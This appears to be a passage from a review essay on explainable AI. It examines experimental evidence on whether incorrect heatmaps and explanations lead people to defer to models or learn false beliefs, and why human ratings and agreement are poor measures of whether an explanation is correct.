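People may have learned to recognise the styles from the AI's answers, and learned what to say about them from the explanations. If so, the accuracy test would understate the danger of circular reinforcement, because a person judging an explanation of a Georgian house presumably relies more on what they think makes a house Georgian than on their ability to recognise one.

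The study's design probably limited how much harm the incorrect explanations could do. During the main task, participants could click a button to reopen the correct descriptions of the styles and check any explanation that seemed odd. The incorrect explanations also did not repeat the same false rule, because they could include features from either of the other two styles. If an explanation method made a consistent error, its users would see the same false rule every time and may have no correct description to check it against.

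Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, found no carry-over in a much larger experiment. They recruited 1,200 people online to tell apart three similar species of wild bee. Each person classified ten pictures alone, ten with an AI that was sometimes wrong, and ten more alone. Two groups saw the AI's answer, and one of them also saw how confident the AI was. Four other groups saw the answer with an explanation, which was either a set of visual concepts marked as relevant or irrelevant, or three similar pictures from the training data. In all six groups, accuracy rose with the AI's help and returned to roughly its original level when people worked alone again.

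The same people often followed the AI when it was wrong. They agreed with it on 47% of the pictures it misclassified when they saw only its answer, and on 69% with one of the two explanation methods that showed similar pictures. Explanations can therefore make people defer to the AI more, with no visible sign of it afterwards.

But overall accuracy doesn't show which beliefs people formed. It could stay the same if people learned one true rule and one false one, and Chiaburu and colleagues did not build a specific error into the AI that they could look for later. They also suspect that people were tired by the last round. Participants earned six cents per set of tasks, so they had little financial incentive to study the bees closely.

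### A consistent error in the advice

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) deliberately built an error into an AI's advice and tested whether people keep an error that the AI has repeatedly made in the same direction. Participants saw only the advice, without explanations, so the experiments cannot show what a wrong explanation does.

Each picture showed an invented tissue sample with 2,500 cells, some dark and some light. Participants had to say whether the patient had an invented disease. They knew from the start that the disease was present if the sample had more dark cells than light ones. (For half of them, the colours were reversed.) The AI was right about every sample except those with 40% dark cells, which it always labelled as diseased. In the first experiment, it was wrong on 10 of the 60 samples.

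The table shows how often participants misclassified these samples. The last column is for people who had not used the AI.

| Experiment | Participants | With the AI | After the AI was gone | Without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 169 | 19% | not tested | 6% |
| 2 | 199 | 35% | 18% | 5–6% |
| 3 | 197 | 37% | 33% | 7% |

The samples were not hard, as the last column shows, and on every other kind of sample the average error rate was 5% or less. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI still made more than three times as many errors on these samples as people who had not, even though both groups were working alone. In the third experiment, AI users' error rate on these samples hardly fell when the AI was switched off.

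The third experiment also had half of the participants do the task alone first, to see whether practice would protect them. They misclassified 7% of the samples on their own and 37% when they then used the AI, the same rate as people who had used it from the beginning.

In the second experiment, 58% of participants who used the AI reported afterwards that they had seen it make mistakes, as did 81% of all participants in the third experiment. Evidently, people can know that an AI makes mistakes without knowing which of their own judgements it has affected.

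Vicente and Matute consider two explanations for the errors people made once they were working without the AI. People may have stopped looking closely at the samples while they had help, and needed time to resume doing so. Or they may have learned a new rule from the AI, such as that a sample with a fair number of dark cells is diseased. The drop in errors from 35% to 18% in the second experiment fits the first explanation, and the persistent errors in the third experiment fit the second.

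People's answers on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells are further evidence of learning. The rule gives no answer for these samples, and the AI had never labelled one. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI called 58% of them diseased, compared with 43% for people who had not. In the third, the figures were 74% and 53%. Inattention alone would not push people's guesses in one direction. But the tests took place in the same session as the AI's advice, so they don't show how long the effect lasts.

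These results seem to conflict with those of Bauer and colleagues, whose participants learned nothing measurable from predictions alone. The likely reason is that a prediction reveals more in one task than in the other. The tissue samples vary in only one respect that matters, so a person who sees the AI label a mostly light sample diseased can learn the false rule directly. A borrower has ten characteristics, and a prediction doesn't show which of them matter. The doctor's situation is more like the borrower task. An estimate that one patient has a 70% chance of disease would not give the doctor any ideas about age, but a red entry would.

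The evidence for the second step of the circularity argument therefore comes from separate studies that each cover part of it. Vicente and Matute exposed people to a consistent error and tested them later, but gave no explanations, while Spitzer and colleagues used incorrect explanations without a consistent error. No experiment has yet shown people the same false explanation repeatedly and then tested them without it. It is reasonable to expect that people with weak prior beliefs would learn the error, but without such an experiment nobody can say how many would or how strongly.

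### Why a learned error can survive correction

People may keep a false belief even after they find out that the explanations behind it were wrong, partly because a false explanation can feel just like a true one. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that both scientists and laypeople use the feeling of understanding to decide whether an explanation is correct, although it is a poor guide. Alchemists surely had this feeling, and so did the ancient physician Galen when he attributed melancholy to black bile.

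Trout traces the feeling of understanding partly to two well-known biases, overconfidence and hindsight. Overconfident people are surer of their judgements than their accuracy warrants. Hindsight bias leads people to think, once they know how something turned out, that they could have predicted it. A doctor who sees age marked in red may find it obvious and take this as a sign of having understood the disease. Trout adds that people tend to stop looking for an explanation once they have the feeling, which would leave a wrong explanation unchallenged.

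*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) draws on experiments by Frank Keil and co-authors, which suggest that people routinely overestimate how deeply they understand things. Some participants in Baer and colleagues' forward simulation experiment also overestimated how deeply they understood the simulated AI.

de Regt (2004), in *Discussion note*, disputes Trout's conclusion that philosophers should keep understanding out of their theories of explanation, and defends a pragmatic conception of understanding that does matter for knowledge. The dispute is about what makes a scientific explanation good. Scientists can at least test an explanation that feels right, but a doctor who never learns what happened to the patients can judge an explanation only by how it feels.

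Even direct correction may not undo a false belief. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) gave students false feedback on a new task, telling real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers then explained that they had chosen the feedback at random in advance. The students understood this, yet those told they had done well still rated their ability higher than those told they had done badly.

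Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, extended this from beliefs about oneself to beliefs about how things in the world are related, the kind of belief a heatmap would change. They gave 60 students descriptions of a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter, and each firefighter's answers to questions about taking risks. The successful firefighter was the risk-taker for half of the students and the cautious one for the other half. The researchers later told some of the students that both cases were made up. They then asked all the students how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would really choose the risky option.

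Among students who did not learn that the cases were fictitious, those who had read about a successful risk-taker thought that successful firefighters would choose the risky option more often, by 54 percentage points. Those who had read about a successful cautious firefighter thought they would choose it less often, by 57 points, which put the two groups 111 points apart. Among students who did learn that the cases were fictitious, the gap was still 54 points, although it should have been about zero because neither group had any evidence left.

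The distance was 74 points for students who had also written an explanation of the connection between risk and success before they learned that the cases were fictitious. With only ten students in each group, the effect of writing an explanation was not significant on this question alone, but it was significant when Anderson and colleagues combined three measures of the same belief.

People may keep believing an explanation even after they lose the evidence that prompted it. Some students reasoned from two cases that hesitant firefighters let people die, and others that reckless ones make fatal mistakes. Both groups still found their explanations convincing after learning that the cases were fictitious. Afterwards, one student who had read about a successful risk-taker warned the researchers that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative", although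 other students had come to believe that risk-takers make worse firefighters. A follow-up by Anderson and New, *Argument availability as a mediator of social theory perseverance*, also examines how far such beliefs depend on which causal arguments come to mind most easily.

Anderson and colleagues point out that it can be reasonable to keep a belief after losing the evidence for it. Even a fictitious case can remind someone of a real reason they had overlooked. But the two groups of students kept opposite beliefs, so at least one group had to be wrong.

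The comparison with AI explanations has limits. These were small experiments with students, who wrote their own explanations, whereas a heatmap only marks a feature and leaves the reader to work out why it matters. Readers could do this quickly for many features. Most doctors, for example, could think of several reasons why an illness might become more common with age, and those reasons would still sound convincing after the hospital announced that the heatmaps were wrong. If the hospital then asked them to judge a corrected heatmap without age in red, some might well object that it left out something important.

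## Why ratings and agreement can favour a wrong explanation

If a doctor objects to a corrected heatmap because it no longer shows age in red, a hospital that collects ratings will record the objection as a fault in the heatmap. The rating doesn't show whether the heatmap or the doctor's belief is wrong. It measures plausibility, or how convincing an explanation seems to a person, and an explanation can be plausible without being correct.

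*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires that a check on an explanation be able to refute it and rest on something the explanation cannot shape. The paper is about written descriptions of a language model's internal states, but the condition applies equally well to heatmaps. A doctor's opinion does not meet this condition if the doctor formed that opinion by looking at the heatmaps.

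Developers also can't assume that making an explanation more plausible will make it more correct. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested several ways of guiding a model's explanations during training. Some made the explanations more plausible but improved their scores on a faithfulness metric less consistently.

### What each measure records

| Measure | What participants do | What researchers compare it with |
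|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction or trust rating | Say how far they agree with statements about the explanation or the AI | Nothing, since the answer is the score |
| Agreement | Say how important they think each feature is | The explanation |
| Overlap with human markings | Mark the right features beforehand | The explanation |
| Forward simulation | Predict the model's output | The model's actual output |

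The first three measures use the participant's current belief as the yardstick. If the belief moves towards the explanation, the score goes up.

Researchers often take their rating questions from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023). The scale treats satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system, so someone who has misunderstood it completely can honestly give the highest rating. Trust ratings are even harder to interpret, because people may trust a system for its good predictions whatever they think of its explanations. When the explanation is a heatmap, looking sensible is particularly weak evidence that it is right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that the output of some heatmap methods does not depend on the model, and warned against relying on visual assessment alone.

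Overlap with human markings looks more objective than ratings because researchers can calculate it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a test called HateExplain in which people highlight the words that justify their decision about a text, and researchers score a model's explanation by how well it matches the highlights. The survey calls the highlights ground truth but lists the score as a measure of plausibility. Plausibility is the better description, because the highlights show why a person would reach the decision, and the model may have used other words.

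Collecting people's markings before they see the explanation helps. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2020) did this so that participants could not copy the heatmap. But what they learned from earlier heatmaps can still influence their markings.

In forward simulation, people's predictions can be checked against the model's actual output, but a good score can still reflect what participants believe about the world. If a model is usually right, a person who knows the subject can predict its output by solving the task. To keep this from raising scores, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people equal numbers of cases that the model had got right and wrong. Because some explanations give away the output, they tested people on different cases from the ones that had been explained to them. They also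 measured how well the same people predicted the model's output before seeing any explanations.

With these controls, most explanations made little difference. The participants were 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics, who predicted how a model would classify film reviews or people's incomes. Of the five explanation methods, only LIME clearly improved these predictions, and only for incomes, where it raised accuracy by 11 percentage points. Another method helped people predict what the model would do if a case changed slightly. The groups were small, so the experiment may have missed effects of the other methods.

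### How agreement can rise while the explanation stays wrong

A small model shows what happens to a measure of agreement when beliefs move. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that the true importance of age is 0, but the explanation always gives it 0.7. A doctor starts out thinking that its importance is 0.1, and at each viewing closes a fifth of the gap between this belief and the explanation. Agreement is 1 minus the gap. After n viewings it is

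1 − 0.6 × 0.8ⁿ

The last column of the table shows how well the doctor would agree with a correct explanation, which gives age a score of 0.

| Viewings | Doctor's belief | Agreement with the incorrect explanation | Agreement with a correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.36 |

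Over ten viewings, agreement with the incorrect explanation rises from 0.40 to 0.94, while agreement with the correct explanation falls from 0.90 to 0.36. A hospital that chose between the explanations by agreement would pick the correct one at the start, but the incorrect one from the third viewing onwards.

The calculation of agreement with the incorrect explanation does not use the true importance of age. If the true importance were 0.7, that column would be the same, but the rise would show a doctor learning something correct.

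A fifth of the gap per viewing is probably too fast. The final beliefs of the property experts in Bauer and colleagues' experiment suggest that they closed about 28% of the gap over eight explanations, or about 4% at each viewing. At that rate, agreement with the incorrect explanation would reach only 0.60 after ten viewings and would overtake agreement with the correct one at the fourteenth. A doctor who uses heatmaps daily could pass that point within a week.

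The model assumes that people move towards the explanation, so it isn't evidence that they do. For ratings, the closest evidence comes from *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020), though its participants rated an AI's answers, not its explanations. In two experiments with 349 people, an AI identified handwritten digits, sometimes wrongly, and participants rated how correct each answer was from 1 to 5. Some also saw an explanation made up of three similar, labelled images from the AI's training data. If the AI had mistaken a 6 for a 0, for instance, the explanation might show zeros that looked like sixes.

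In the first experiment, people gave the wrong answers an average rating of 1.82 with explanations and 1.62 with unrelated images. The number of errors they saw had a larger effect. People rated the wrong answers at 1.23 when 3% of the AI's answers were wrong, 1.93 when 30% were, and 1.99 when 60% were. The pattern was similar in the second experiment, which used lower error rates. People who saw more errors trusted the AI less overall, but they judged each error more leniently.

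This could be because exposure changed the standard people used to judge answers, but there are other possibilities. At the lowest error rate in each experiment, each person would have seen only one wrong answer, so the ratings may depend partly on which digits people saw. Repeated exposure also did not persuade people that a 6 was a 0. Everyone can read digits, and the ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale.

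### Ratings of sound, spurious and random heatmaps

Agreement and ratings can also fail without any change of belief, if people don't mark down an incorrect explanation even when they first see it. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested this in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* by asking people to guess someone's age from a photograph with the help of a model's prediction. Each group had about 83 people, and each person made ten guesses.

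Three groups saw a heatmap with every prediction, and all the predictions came from the same good model. One group saw sound heatmaps, which came from that model and mostly highlighted the eyes, lines on the face and the area around the mouth. Another saw spurious heatmaps, which often highlighted the background as well as the face. These came from a different model, which the researchers had trained on photographs whose background brightness varied with the person's age. The third group saw random heatmaps, with patches of colour placed around the edge of the photograph. The spurious and random heatmaps therefore gave a wrong explanation of the model whose predictions people were using.

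At the end, participants rated the explanations on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were 5.37 for sound heatmaps, 5.05 for spurious ones and 4.71 for random ones. These are in the right order, but even the random heatmaps, whose patches of colour had nothing to do with the face, scored above the midpoint of 4.

Part of the reason may be that participants gave a single rating for both how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable. A patch of red on a wall is easy to understand but a poor reason for guessing that someone is 40. The good predictions may also have contributed. One participant said the AI had recognised faces poorly, but went along with it because the ages sounded about right.

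The heatmaps made no significant difference to people's guesses either. On average, people were wrong by 10.0 years on their own and by 8.4 years when they saw only the model's prediction. When they also saw a heatmap, they were wrong by 8.0 years if it was sound, 8.5 if it was spurious and 8.7 if it was random. Chu and colleagues also report that faulty heatmaps did not significantly reduce trust, but they measured trust as the distance between a person's guess and the prediction. That distance shows how much people deferred to the model, not what they thought of the heatmaps.

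### What people said they understood

Anyone can see when a heatmap has missed the face, so the age experiment was a fairly easy test of whether people notice errors. The forward simulation experiment with random curves was harder. Baer and colleagues gave each curve other peaks and valleys about as large as the hidden one, so participants could not find the hidden peak or valley without the heatmap. Participants also had no relevant knowledge, so they could judge the heatmaps only by the feedback from the practice trials.

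Average accuracy fell from 69.0% with fully correct heatmaps to 52.5% with the least correct ones. In the fully correct group, some people scored highly and others did little better than guessing. In the groups whose heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. Errors in the heatmaps seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse. There was no meaningful difference between the 70% and 55% groups, so most of the drop in accuracy had already occurred when the heatmaps were 70% correct.

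People's assessments of their own understanding fell much less, and they seem far too high given how few people could name the pattern the AI used. In the 70% group, about 20 of 50 people said they understood the AI, but only four could name the pattern. In the 55% group, about 18 of 48 said they understood it, and two could name the pattern.

The ratings were related to performance only when the heatmaps were fully correct. In that group, the correlations between accuracy and the five rating questions ranged from .28 to .43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the other groups, they were mostly close to zero. Even with fully correct heatmaps, the relationship appeared mainly among people who predicted the AI well, although this comparison rests on two groups of fewer than 30 people. This makes it hard to use ratings to find out whether explanations are correct, because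 the ratings were related to understanding only when the explanations were already correct.

Good predictions did not guarantee a correct understanding either. Of the 23 people who predicted well with fully correct heatmaps, only 12 could name the pattern that the AI used. The nine who named a wrong one may have learned to link the shape under the red area with an answer without being able to describe the link. They may also have formed a false belief about the AI that did not affect their predictions. Such a belief could still affect how they judge a new explanation, and their forward simulation scores would not reveal it.

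No group in the experiment saw the curves without a heatmap. Scores near 50% in the two worst groups could therefore mean that the heatmaps contained no usable information, or that they drew attention away from the right part of the curve. The experiment also does not show how much the correct heatmaps helped compared with having none. The rating questions came from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which researchers have not properly validated, and the simulated AI was simpler than most real ones. The experiment tests whether people rate incorrect explanations lower than correct ones, but not whether ratings rise as people learn a consistent error.

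### Satisfaction and performance in other experiments

The weak link between ratings and performance also appears in tasks that don't involve random curves. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people choose the best age to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Everyone saw the right answer after each of ten practice cases. One group also received useful explanations, such as that a person with a long life expectancy should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another group received sham explanations, which are random or empty explanations shown as a control. In this study they were empty and contained little more than the statement that the best age would bring the most money.

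In ten further cases without help, people who had seen useful explanations were wrong by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years after sham explanations and 2.87 years after none. The difference between the useful and sham groups was significant, but both groups were equally satisfied with the AI assistant. Shymanski and colleagues had similarly found in their chess experiment that a survey alone would not have shown the advantage of useful explanations.

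The sham explanations in the pension experiment were empty rather than false, so the experiment doesn't show how people rate false explanations. But people who did better in the test were more satisfied with the practice they had received, and they had seen their results before they filled in the survey. Ratings can therefore partly reflect how well people think they have done. In ordinary use, where nobody tells people how well they did, their ratings may depend on how confident they feel.

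People's confidence is also a poor guide to whether their judgements are right. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) asked 50 people to judge from heatmaps which of two concepts had more effect on an image model's output. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Hase and Bansal tested whether students' ratings of explanations predicted how accurately the students could predict a model's answers. The students rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model had reached its answer. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −3 and +5 percentage points, so the ratings may have been slightly useful for predicting accuracy or not useful at all. One of the best-rated explanations, which combined several methods,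 did not clearly help people predict the model's answers.

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three heatmap methods on participants' ratings, participants' performance and computed scores. The 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, used heatmaps to estimate how often an image classifier was right about different classes of object. The three groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or trust. The group using a method called Grad-CAM made the best estimates, with an average error of 18 percentage points, compared with 20 and 21 for the other two groups. But another method, Guided Backpropagation, had the best result on four of the seven computed scores.

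A developer could have concluded that the methods were equally good, that Grad-CAM was best or that Guided Backpropagation was best, depending on the measure. Kares and colleagues had no correct explanation fixed in advance to compare the heatmaps with, so their results can't show which ones described the classifier most accurately.

### What human ratings can establish

Faithfulness metrics also have flaws, such as giving credit to suppressor variables, so the problems with human ratings don't justify replacing people with computed scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also notes that metrics rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions about the same kind of explanation.

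Computed scores also don't measure whether anyone can use the explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives an extreme example. One program describes a language model's internal state in words, and another tries to reconstruct the state from the description. The two programs could develop a private code of meaningless words and still get an excellent score for reconstruction. The score would not reveal the problem, but anyone asked to rate the description for clarity would notice it at once.

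Even a heatmap that isn't gibberish can fail in this way. In the experiment with random curves, 23 people described only the coloured areas, not the curve, when asked what pattern the AI used. Some had seen fully correct heatmaps. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments on heatmaps, notes that a heatmap shows users where a model is attending but not what it does with the information. Only people can report that this confuses them or that they need more detail.

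Ratings are good evidence about clarity, perceived usefulness and whether people would want to use an explanation. They are most informative when the explanations being compared are equally correct. If two groups see the same importance scores, one as a heatmap and the other as a list, a difference in their ratings must come from the presentation. But if the groups see different scores, the better-rated explanation may be clearer, or it may just be closer to what people already believed.

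A low rating is worth investigating in either case, but no rating, low or high, shows whether an explanation is right. Shymanski and colleagues cite evidence that ratings mean more when they come from experts in the subject. This is plausible for doctors whose knowledge comes from research on the disease, but a doctor's rating is less reassuring if the doctor learned what to look for from the heatmaps.

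## When users notice wrong explanations

In several experiments, participants saw many errors and kept rejecting them, mostly in tasks where they could see the right answer for themselves. These results contradict the strong version of the circularity argument, which holds that people come to approve of whatever they have seen often enough, so users would eventually accept almost any explanation.

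### Boxes around faces

In explanatory interactive learning, users correct a model's explanations and an algorithm adjusts the model to fit the corrections. If seeing wrong explanations impaired users' judgement, their corrections would make the model worse. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) tested one way this could happen by examining whether wrong explanations affect how people correct later ones.

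Participants saw heavily blurred photographs, each containing one face. A box supposedly marked the part of the picture that had led an image classifier to detect the face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to where they thought the face was. There was no classifier, and the researchers had placed the boxes themselves. A wrong box either missed the face completely or covered only a quarter of the correct area, so these explanations were wrong about where the face was.

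In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 pictures, and 16 of the boxes were wrong. One group saw 12 of the 16 wrong boxes in the first half, another saw 8 in each half, and a third saw 12 in the second half. The table shows how much of the face people's final boxes covered and how much those boxes overlapped with the wrong boxes people had been given. The last column is a combined rating, from 1 to 7, of the classifier's accuracy and trustworthiness.

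| Wrong boxes came | Face covered | Overlap with wrong boxes, easy pictures | Overlap with wrong boxes, hard pictures | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly early | 76% | 14% | 19% | 3.06 |
| Evenly | 75% | 15% | 24% | 3.11 |
| Mostly late | 76% | 13% | 24% | 3.13 |

The order made almost no difference to how well people corrected the boxes, and none to their ratings. The only clear effect was on hard pictures with wrong boxes, where people who saw most of the errors early agreed less with the classifier than the other two groups did. The difference looks small, but even someone who corrected every box perfectly would have scored 12.5% agreement, because half of the wrong boxes covered a quarter of the correct area. People came close to that score on easy pictures.

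People who saw wrong boxes early agreed less with later ones, which is the opposite of what circular reinforcement would produce.

The second experiment, with 354 people, had two sessions of 40 pictures. In the first session, 24, 16 or 8 of the boxes were wrong, depending on the group. Participants then waited five seconds while the classifier supposedly learned from everyone's feedback, and all of them did the same second session. In that session, each group's boxes covered 78% of the face on average, and the groups did not differ in how much they agreed with the classifier. Where the box was wrong, people who had started with 24 wrong boxes covered 68% of the face, compared with 70% for people who had started with 8. This difference was small but statistically significant. Pesenti and colleagues think that the group that started with 24 wrong boxes may have relied on the classifier a little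 more because it seemed to have improved, or that the difference may be noise.

They conclude that the order of explanations is not a serious problem for this way of training models. That seems right for tasks like theirs, where participants already knew what a face looks like and could look for it themselves. Participants also couldn't learn a false rule from the errors, because a misplaced box in one picture doesn't show where the face will be in the next. The experiments show that people can see many wrong explanations without becoming worse judges of them, but they don't test what happens when the same false rule comes up every time.

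### When first impressions matter

An earlier experiment with faces had a similar result. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), 153 people reviewed 90 photographs in which a simulated system had put boxes around faces. The photographs were not blurred, and the errors were obvious, either a box around something that was not a face or a face without a box. Everyone saw 18 errors, but depending on the group, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%. The order of the errors had no detectable effect on trust.

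People who corrected the system's errors by redrawing the boxes trusted it less, and thought it less accurate, than people who only said whether each result was right. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the extra work made the errors more memorable. Participants had little trouble noticing the errors. The researchers excluded only 4 of the original 157 people for misjudging more than a quarter of the system's correct results or more than a quarter of its errors. But the boxes were the system's answers, not explanations of them.

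First impressions mattered much more in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022), which extends a study the researchers published the year before. In it, 110 students checked whether kitchen staff followed rules such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The students had 30 cooking videos and a system that searched them for actions, objects and places. The system recognised some things well, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapples. Half of the students started with rules that showed its strengths, and half with rules that showed its weaknesses.

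Students who saw the strengths first got more of the rules wrong, apparently because they relied on the system too much. Students who saw the weaknesses first were more careful, like the people who started with Pesenti and colleagues' hard pictures, and made fewer mistakes. But they underestimated how well the system recognised the things it was good at, so their mental model of it was less accurate.

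About half of the students also saw explanations, which showed the video segments behind each search result and what the system had detected in them. The explanations did not protect students from a misleading first impression. When the students later predicted how the system would classify new images, they were right 60% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50% for guessing, but those with explanations were more confident in their predictions.

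The kitchen task differs from the face tasks in several ways. Students chose what to search for, so they didn't all see the same results, and they could not correct the system. The order studied was that of errors in the search results, since nobody had made the explanations wrong on purpose. The most important difference is probably the work it took to find an error. The right answer was available in all of these tasks, but the work involved made it tempting not to look for it in the kitchen task. A misplaced box and the face it has missed are in the same picture, whereas to find out that the system had overlooked a pineapple, a student had to open a video listed as not containing one and watch it. There were usually more of these videos than videos with a match, and Nourani and colleagues expect that students missed many of the errors among them.

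### Birds and expertise

Some people can't find the right answer however hard they look. Morrison and colleagues studied this by showing their bird pictures to both experienced birdwatchers and beginners. They measured each participant's skill with a test of six birds of varying difficulty, rather than asking people how good they were. Each participant then identified 12 birds with the AI's help. The advice and the explanation were both right for three birds, both wrong for three, and only one of them was right for the other six.

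Some participants saw written explanations that named features such as a yellow belly or black stripes on the breast. A written explanation was incorrect if it didn't fit the species the AI named. One listed a grey head for the cerulean warbler, which doesn't have one. Other participants saw three similar pictures, and the explanation was incorrect if at least two showed a different species.

In their review of earlier work, Baer and colleagues report that incorrect explanations made people less accurate, particularly non-experts. This would make sense if people need their own knowledge to catch an error. An expert knows what a cerulean warbler looks like and can ignore the grey head in the description. A beginner can see that the description doesn't fit the bird in the picture, but can't tell whether the description or the name is wrong. If the beginner decides the name is wrong, noticing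 the error leads to the wrong answer.

In one case, an explanation that counted as incorrect could still have helped. The AI had mistaken a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, but the three example pictures were inconsistent with this advice because they all showed Tennessee warblers. A participant who trusted the pictures over the name could have found the correct answer.

Researchers also cannot assign expertise at random, so birdwatchers may differ from beginners in other ways, such as how carefully they look or how much they care about the result. This experiment, unlike the one with photographs of buildings, did not test people alone afterwards, so it provides evidence about deference but not about whether anyone learned the errors.

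### Logic puzzles that people could have checked

In principle, anyone can check the answer to a logic puzzle by working through it. In *Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues), 22 master's students in artificial intelligence solved 19 logic puzzles with the help of an imitation of ChatGPT, whose answers the researchers had prepared. The AI answered 13 puzzles correctly, seven with a sound explanation and six with a misleading one that gave a false reason for the right answer. In one of these six, the odd word out was "flowers", because the other words were names of flowers. The AI chose the right word but explained that the others were colours.

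The AI gave the students the right answer in both cases, but they were much less accurate when the explanation was misleading, and not significantly less confident. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that the students did not realise the explanations were misleading and did not check the answers, although they could easily have done so. If so, being able to check an answer is not enough to protect people, because they may not bother.

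The result may also mean that some students noticed the fault in the explanation about colours and drew the wrong conclusion from it, as a beginner might with the birds. A student who believed the explanation would have chosen "flowers" and been right. Students who got the puzzle wrong had to reject the AI's answer, and a likely reason is that the explanation looked odd. This reading fits Cabitza and colleagues' name for the effect, the "XAI halo effect", by which they mean that a poor explanation makes users wary of good advice.

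The puzzles were also harder to check than they sound. In a parallel study in the same setting, people without AI got slightly more than half of their answers wrong. Misleading explanations harmed the weakest students most, presumably because they were the least able to work out the answers themselves. The researchers describe the study as exploratory because it had so few students and puzzles. It also compared different puzzles with one another, although the ones with misleading explanations were, if anything, easier.

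The form of an explanation may affect whether people check it. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared written explanations with heatmaps in a clinical setting. When the AI's advice was wrong, people were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with written explanations than with heatmaps. One possible reason the researchers give is that the text sounded assertive or human. Fluent text can also make people feel that someone has already done the checking, while a heatmap shows them where to look.

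### When the fault is inside the model

Even a person who knows the right answer to every case may not be able to tell how a model reached it. Someone who knows dog breeds can check whether a network named the right breed, but not whether it relied on a tag that happens to appear on most pictures of that breed.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people find such faults. They deliberately trained faulty models on pictures in which a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background indicated one of the classes. They counted a model as faulty if adding this signal to pictures of other classes changed its answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time. The researchers therefore knew what each model relied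 on.

They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told some participants beforehand that the model might rely on irrelevant signals. Participants saw either no explanations or one of three kinds: heatmaps, scores for how much the model's output depended on chosen concepts such as stripes, or the training pictures that had influenced the model most. The table gives the median answers.

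| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who had not been warned were less keen on the faulty model when they had explanations, but their median answer was still a neutral 3. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanation methods led them to reject it. Among people who had been warned, only those with concept scores rejected it. However, the warning also lowered the median answer for the sound model by one point among people with concept scores, so it may simply have made them stricter.

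The heatmaps were part of the problem. When the researchers put a tag on X-rays of hands, heatmaps highlighted it even for models that did not rely on it, much as they highlighted the watermarks on cats and dogs in the experiment by Clark and colleagues. No heatmap method reliably revealed that the faulty model relied on a blurred background. A user who did not know what to look for could therefore have judged a sound model to be faulty and missed the fault in another.

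*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a more optimistic view, stated in its subtitle, that some explanations "may be effective" for finding unknown signals of this kind. It proposes a computed score for comparing explanation methods on this task. But a high score would show only that a method's output contains the information, not that people could find it without knowing what to look for, as those in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment had to.

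### Does being able to check protect people?

These results suggest the hypothesis that people catch errors when they can check the answer without the explanation. This would explain why Pesenti and colleagues' participants did well, why beginners did worse than birdwatchers, and why people had trouble with the dog breed classifier. It also fits the argument in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations are useful when they help people verify an answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), the AI solved mazes and marked the path it had taken. When its answer was wrong, the path went through a wall. This explanation was as easy to check as the position of a face, and the paper reports that explanations can reduce overreliance under such conditions.

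Explanations that don't make checking easier seem to do little to help people reject wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

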